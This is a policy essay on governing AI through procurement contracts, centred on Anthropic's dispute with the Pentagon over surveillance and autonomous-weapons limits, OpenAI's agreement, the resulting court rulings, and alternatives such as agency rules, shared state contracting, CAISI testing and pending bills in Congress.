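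The most prominent fight over such limits began at the Department of Defense. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's policy for the department always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that these prohibitions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see the department's prompts. In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction before it deployed Claude on a new platform. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

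Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy on January 9, 2026. In his AI strategy memo, he directed officials to put **any lawful use** language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. This language lets the government use a system for any lawful purpose, even if the vendor's own policy forbids it. Hegseth also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

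Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's two refusals in emails to the Pentagon. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI had made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier on security grounds. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

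Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, giving departments that depended on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Claude was still used in that weekend's strikes on Iran, according to reports cited in Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026). The Washington Post reported that commanders had become so dependent on Claude that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it if Anthropic tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready. Tillipman concludes that in national security a vendor may not be able to terminate its contract at all.

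The Pentagon objects to a supplier having control over military operations. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and said those decisions belonged to the president and the American people. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to one of their limits if the department called for permission in real time. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backs the Pentagon's position, similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a military cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system.

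A commander cannot wait for a company to answer the phone, which is a good reason for the department to buy from someone else. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the department and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The designation is harder to justify for that reason. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally signed it, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

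### OpenAI's agreement and its amendment

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement hours after Hegseth's post. The company accepted use for "all lawful purposes" and said the deal contained the same two limits Anthropic had sought. After a public backlash, including a boycott by users, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced amendments on March 2. One forbids "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. Altman admitted the original deal had been rushed and "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

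Anthropic wanted exceptions to lawful use that would have barred the two uses even where the government considered them legal. OpenAI's published language mostly defines its limits by existing law and policy, including the Fourth Amendment and the department's directive on autonomous weapons. If government lawyers concluded that officials may buy Americans' location records from a data broker without a warrant, Anthropic's exception could still stop the department from using AI to search the records of millions of people. A limit defined by existing law might not, because the government interprets the law first and the vendor can dispute its reading only afterwards.

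The amendment sounds closer to Anthropic's position, but two phrases could weaken its ban on domestic surveillance. The opening phrase, "Consistent with applicable laws", may simply reinforce the ban or may limit it to surveillance that is already illegal. Tillipman thinks the rest of the published language favours the second reading. The word "intentionally" could also exclude surveillance that is a by-product of other work. If analysts use the system to trace a foreign smuggling network and it also produces detailed profiles of forty Americans who wrote to the smugglers, the department could say that it never intended to monitor them. Tillipman proposes defining domestic surveillance to include foreseeable by-products of this kind, or requiring set procedures whenever they appear.

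Contract limits defined by law still have some value. OpenAI generally could not sue over a violation of somebody else's Fourth Amendment rights, but it could claim that the government had broken its contract. OpenAI also says the agreement refers to the relevant laws "as they exist today", so relaxing them later would not loosen the contract. In her Washington Technology article, Tillipman finds limited support for this in the published text, which cites the weapons directive by its date, January 25, 2023. If OpenAI is right, the contract would bind the department to rules it could otherwise rewrite.

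Anthropic's wording was clearer about who decides, but someone would still have had to judge when surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance. Since Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, it would have had to learn of a breach from leaks, news reports or a contractor who talked about it.

### A safety stack can refuse in time

OpenAI defends its agreement mainly by saying that it does not rely on the contract's words alone. The company says it provides its models only through its own cloud, keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack and has security-cleared employees involved in the deployment. It can run and update classifiers, programs that detect particular kinds of request, and says it can use them to "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits. A classifier could block a forbidden request before the model answers it, while a lawsuit would follow months later.

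OpenAI, which accepted any lawful use, may therefore have more practical control than Anthropic, which refused it. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems. Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security users, has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. Michael's fear of a supplier that interferes during an operation fits OpenAI's description of its arrangement better than it fits Claude Gov. Tillipman writes that the government accepted OpenAI's structure because it removes the risk of a mid-operation shutdown, but this is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's ability to change its classifiers on its own.

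The safety stack's legal standing is uncertain because the contract also allows all lawful purposes. If a classifier blocks a lawful request, the department could demand its removal and OpenAI could cite its discretion. Hegseth's memo suggests that the department would demand removal, and Altman's remarks to employees suggest that he knows this. He told them that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and said he hoped that good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted. On that account, the safety stack lasts only as long as OpenAI's models are good enough for the government to tolerate it. In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei dismissed the protections as "safety theater", though he was writing about a rival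 that had just taken his company's place.

Reading the full agreement would settle several of these questions, but neither side has published it. OpenAI has not said whether it is an OT agreement, a FAR contract or a commercial deal through another company, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Contract Disputes Act applies. They also cannot see whether the government may override a classifier, how much notice OpenAI must give before terminating, or how the contract defines domestic surveillance. Without those terms, any claim that the limits are firm or worthless is a guess.

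### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the department had acted under two laws. On August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most claims. One of the laws, section 3252 of Title 10, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system, and the court held that Anthropic did not meet that definition. It also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it in public. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The court accepted that the department may choose whichever vendor it likes.

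The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, instead ruled against Anthropic on September 25, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Its case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which has a broader definition of risk. Two of the three judges held that the Act covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive, according to extracts from the opinion in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic has no remote off switch, but the majority reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department cannot keep using old versions forever.

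That reasoning applies to every AI developer, including the ones the Pentagon still buys from. Anthropic differed because it had refused "a contract term that the Department deemed essential". The majority gave that refusal as the explanation for the exclusion and as its reason for rejecting the free-speech claim. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the Act was aimed at intentional subversion and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces limits on its product. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". A vendor that wants to enforce a limit against the department therefore has to consider the risk of that designation as well as the loss of a contract.

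On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026) wrote that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion under the 2018 Act remains in force.

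## How far contract rules reach, and what legislation and regulation can do instead

Suppose a private insurer uses the same AI model as the benefits agency to decide which disability claims to pay. The agency's contract may require a human to review every refusal, but the insurer never signed that contract and only has to follow insurance law. Contract terms therefore don't directly govern purely commercial uses of AI. They can still affect those uses indirectly if an agency's demands lead the developer to change a model that businesses also use.

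In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, Tillipman (2026) argues that this indirect effect can be large. In her view, regulation by contract is a poor way to restrain the government's own use of AI tools but is "highly effective at conscripting the market that supplies them". An agency can make what it wants from vendors a condition of sale, while a vendor that dislikes how an agency uses its product can do little about it, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed.

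### From a preference to a condition of sale

Suppose the benefits agency scores bids for its claims system and adds five points if the underlying model has gone through a federal safety evaluation. Firm A scores 88 on everything else and Firm B scores 91, but only A's model has been evaluated, so A wins by 93 to 91. No one has required the evaluation, but B now has a reason to ask its model's developer to submit the model for one, or to build its next product on a different model. Once most bidders use evaluated models, the agency loses little by refusing to consider the rest. Tillipman thinks the scoring advantage is often more powerful at first than a formal requirement, because vendors change their behaviour before anyone has announced a mandate.

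The requirement can then spread to firms that never deal with the government. Sometimes an agency orders its prime contractor to pass it on to subcontractors, as the Department of Energy does with a 2026 clause on "unbiased" AI that applies at every tier. Even without such an order, a prime contractor that must certify compliance will want matching promises from its suppliers.

This is consistent with Tillipman's point that a small contractor cannot win concessions from a large AI developer, because the contractor can still choose a different model. The pressure should therefore work best on things a developer does once for all its customers, such as submitting a model for evaluation, and worst on things it would have to do separately for each contractor, such as opening its logs.

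The insurer would benefit in the same uneven way. If evaluators find a security flaw before release, the developer will probably fix it for everyone. But if the agency wants special settings, the developer can sell it a separate government version and leave the commercial one unchanged.

Federal decisions can affect commercial customers. After the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, at least 100 of its customers, including pharmaceutical and financial technology companies, asked to pause or cancel their contracts, according to a statement by the company's lawyer reported in Axios' *AI policy's new power center*. Anthropic gave that figure while trying to prove harm in court, and the customers who asked to pause may not have left. They were also reacting to a federal blacklisting, which is much harsher than losing a few points in a bid.

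### Accessibility, cloud security and defence suppliers

Tillipman cites three programmes in which federal buying requirements spread or hardened.

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. Congress added the section in 1986 and strengthened it in 1998. Vendors had to document how accessible their products were, and other public bodies and companies began asking for the same documents. Many vendors found it cheaper to build one accessible product than to maintain separate federal and commercial versions.

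FedRAMP, the cloud authorisation programme, started in 2011 as guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. It soon became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to the government. Congress put it into law in December 2022.

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) requires defence contractors to show that they protect sensitive information. Tillipman traces it to a 2010 executive order. In December 2019 Congress told the Pentagon to develop a cybersecurity framework for its suppliers but left the design to the department. The rule that put CMMC into contracts took effect in November 2025, after contractors had lobbied for years to narrow it.

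FedRAMP and CMMC support Tillipman's claim that a policy can become a condition of business before Congress writes it into law. But FedRAMP took 11 years to go from guidance to statute, and CMMC took 15 years to go from executive order to contract clause. Tillipman chose programmes that became binding, so they cannot show how often a federal preference fades away. Section 508 is her clearest example of an effect on the commercial market, and it was based on a statute from the beginning.

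### "Voluntary" testing of frontier models

Tillipman expects the same thing to happen to the government's testing of frontier models, the most capable AI systems. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the section containing these provisions authorises mandatory licensing.

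Tillipman accepts that this disclaimer may be sincere, since agencies do not need a licensing power to favour vendors that take part. Agencies may also welcome the test because few could assess a model's cyber capabilities themselves. A vendor that loses a contract as a result could challenge the published terms of the competition, but perhaps not the classified threshold behind them.

The White House met its August 1 deadline, an official told Axios, and on August 4 officials went over the framework with invited companies. *‘Baffling’* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that the White House did not plan to release the document, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that it was still unpublished on October 13. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether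 the framework mentions federal contracts.

The administration has been more open about a separate agreement. In late September, six developers signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball describes it as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

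Events have supported Tillipman's doubts about the word "voluntary" more than her prediction about procurement. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited for approval before releasing it widely. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing without rules from Congress. OpenAI may also have wanted to protect its federal business, but export controls were the more immediate threat.

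A procurement mandate could still follow. In May, the administration was considering whether to require Pentagon safety tests for models that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Such a requirement would be close to the condition of sale that Tillipman predicts.

### Domestic surveillance as a test case

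Suppose Americans want a rule requiring officials to get a warrant before using AI to search location records bought from data brokers. The government could put that rule in a contract, an agency regulation or a statute.

| | Contract | Agency regulation | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | The agency and the vendor that signed | Those whom Congress lets the agency regulate; a purchasing rule binds agencies and contractors | Anyone Congress names, within constitutional limits |
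| Who debates it in public | Usually nobody before signing | The agency, which normally publishes a draft and takes comments | Congress, through hearings and recorded votes |
| Who interprets it | The agency first; a court or appeals board if the vendor objects | The agency first, then the courts | Agencies first, then the courts |
| How it changes | The parties amend it, sometimes within days | The agency makes a new rule, or sometimes a temporary exception | Congress passes another law |
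| Who can enforce it | The parties | The agency, and sometimes people whom a breach harms | Whoever Congress empowers, such as a regulator or the people harmed |
| How fast officials can make it | Days to months | Months to years | Usually years, occasionally weeks in a crisis |

Bilateral deals are quick partly because only the two parties have a say in them. OpenAI and the Pentagon negotiated their agreement in a few days and announced amendments the following week. GSA's AI clause took more than seven months to go from first draft to effect, but in that time the agency accepted some changes that industry groups had requested, as Robles reported.

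Some limits on surveillance apply without any contract. Tillipman points to the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which generally requires a court order for electronic surveillance inside the United States for foreign intelligence. Those limits would still apply if the Pentagon replaced OpenAI, whereas OpenAI's contractual ban would cover only OpenAI's products. Court review under FISA also generally comes before the surveillance starts, while a vendor usually has to wait until afterwards to bring a contract claim.

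Public law has gaps too. Government lawyers have argued that officials need no warrant for data that anyone can buy. The House passed a bill in April 2024 to stop agencies from buying such records without a court order, but the Senate did not pass it. Secrecy also makes laws hard to enforce. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a foreign surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not show that the government would intercept their communications. For several years, a vendor's ban might therefore be the only explicit limit on AI searches of bought records, even if it is weak.

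Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, thinks relying on such bans is a mistake. Gantt, a Harvard law student, agrees with Anthropic's two limits but objects mainly to a private company setting them, whereas Tillipman criticises the use of a contract to do so. Voters cannot remove Anthropic's board, and a new board could quietly drop the limits. The company filed for a stock market listing in June 2026, and Gantt expects shareholders to make a costly principle harder to keep.

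He also argues that private limits reduce the pressure for legislation. If the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, he writes, no legislator would have held a hearing. He cites FISA as a historical example, which Congress passed in 1978 after a Senate investigation exposed CIA and FBI spying on Americans.

Gantt's argument about democratic legitimacy is strong, but his claim about political pressure is harder to establish. FISA shows that a scandal can lead to a law, but it doesn't show that a contractual limit would have prevented that law. The delay also harmed the people whom the agencies spied on before 1978. Much of his worry is about terms that take effect without public notice, and the government could address that by publishing them.

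Congress can also use contracts to carry out a law. Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, propose that Congress bar contractors from supplying AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, or make the Pentagon certify that it does not use AI for those purposes. Their precedent is Section 889 of a 2018 defence law, which restricts purchases involving certain Chinese companies. Agencies implemented it through the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). One part forbids agencies to contract with a firm that uses restricted equipment from those companies, even if only for commercial work. That part extended the law far into private business, but it took effect two years after Congress passed the law.

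### The case for using procurement now

An agency that signs a contract next month cannot wait two years for a statute. In their proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, Kim and Kesari argue that states can improve AI contracts under their existing authority. They want standard clauses, closer review of riskier systems and a fact sheet from each vendor on topics such as training data, known limitations and test results. San José already sorts purchases by risk, approving low-risk tools quickly and putting high-risk ones through a full assessment.

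State AI contracts could do more to address transparency, fairness and accountability. Kim and Kesari classified 3,771 provisions in 215 such contracts and found that 5.3% dealt with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. These percentages suggest that the subjects get little attention, though they do not measure a contract's strength, since one good audit clause can matter more than twenty pages of boilerplate.

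Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's automated system for unemployment benefits wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of fraud. The contract had no meaningful requirement for independent performance audits, which Kim and Kesari think could have exposed the system's 93% false-positive rate. An audit clause might have stopped the accusations early if officials had used it, but it would not have compensated the people already accused. They won a $20 million settlement through a class action.

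Governments can also gain bargaining power by acting together. The GovAI Coalition, which San José launched in 2023, develops shared AI policies and contract language for public agencies. *The Power of the Collective Purse* (Sharma and Adler, 2024) reports that members struggled to get vendors to complete a fact sheet when each asked alone but had more success as a group. The coalition had about 300 members then and has more than 3,000 now, from 900 agencies. Sharma and Adler point out that state and local governments spent about $1.3 trillion on procurement in 2019, more than twice the federal total. But most of that money was not spent on AI, and they acknowledge that a few dominant AI companies may still have more bargaining power.

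The coalition is a counterexample to Tillipman's complaint about closed negotiations. Anyone may attend the meetings where it develops its standards, but only approved government members can vote, and vendors may comment but not market their products. Federal agencies could write common terms in the same way, without a new law. Shared contracting can also spread mistakes. Kim and Kesari report that more than four in five state AI contracts in one dataset came through a single cooperative purchasing platform, so one weak clause can end up in many governments' contracts.

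These are good reasons to improve contracts now. But better contracts do little for the insurer's customers, who need protection from a company that may never sell anything to the government.

### Public standards and the bills in Congress

For frontier models, Tillipman wants the government to build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. CAISI had completed more than 40 model assessments by May 2026 under publicly announced agreements with developers. Under her plan, CAISI would publish the standards and a common testing method, and accredited outside assessors would run tests in secure settings. The NSA would contribute classified information about threats but would not decide which models are covered. Exact prompts and attack methods would stay secret so that developers could not train their models to pass.

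With the work divided this way, no single institution needs early access to every powerful model. An institution with that access would be an attractive target for spies and industry pressure. Public standards would also let the benefits agency's contracting officer see what a test covered. A model that passed a cybersecurity test could still misread medical evidence, so the agency would need to test it on old claims as well.

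CAISI is itself vulnerable to political pressure. A week after Trump signed the June order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order. Moving decisions to CAISI would not guarantee openness unless Congress required publication. Tillipman asks Congress to give CAISI money and statutory backing, which it currently lacks. Outside assessors would need safeguards too, because an auditor that depends on a developer for its fees has a reason to be lenient. Accreditation would help only if CAISI could withdraw it.

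Congress has several proposals for stronger powers, but none was law on December 4, 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in Transformer, an AI policy publication. It describes three main ones, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards.
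- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

An agency can refuse to buy a dangerous model, but its contract cannot stop the insurer from buying that model. The liability provision could also help people who have no contract with the developer. If an AI agent damaged a hospital's computer systems, for example, the hospital might be able to claim against the developer.

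The bills also show the limits of legislation. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. A statute can also give the executive too much discretion. The Center for American Progress wants any new power to restrict models to come with mandatory disclosure and court review, so that a president could not secretly favour one company over another.

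Blocking dangerous models would not prevent surveillance either. A regulator could approve a model as safe, and the Pentagon could then use it to search Americans' location records unless another law prevented that.
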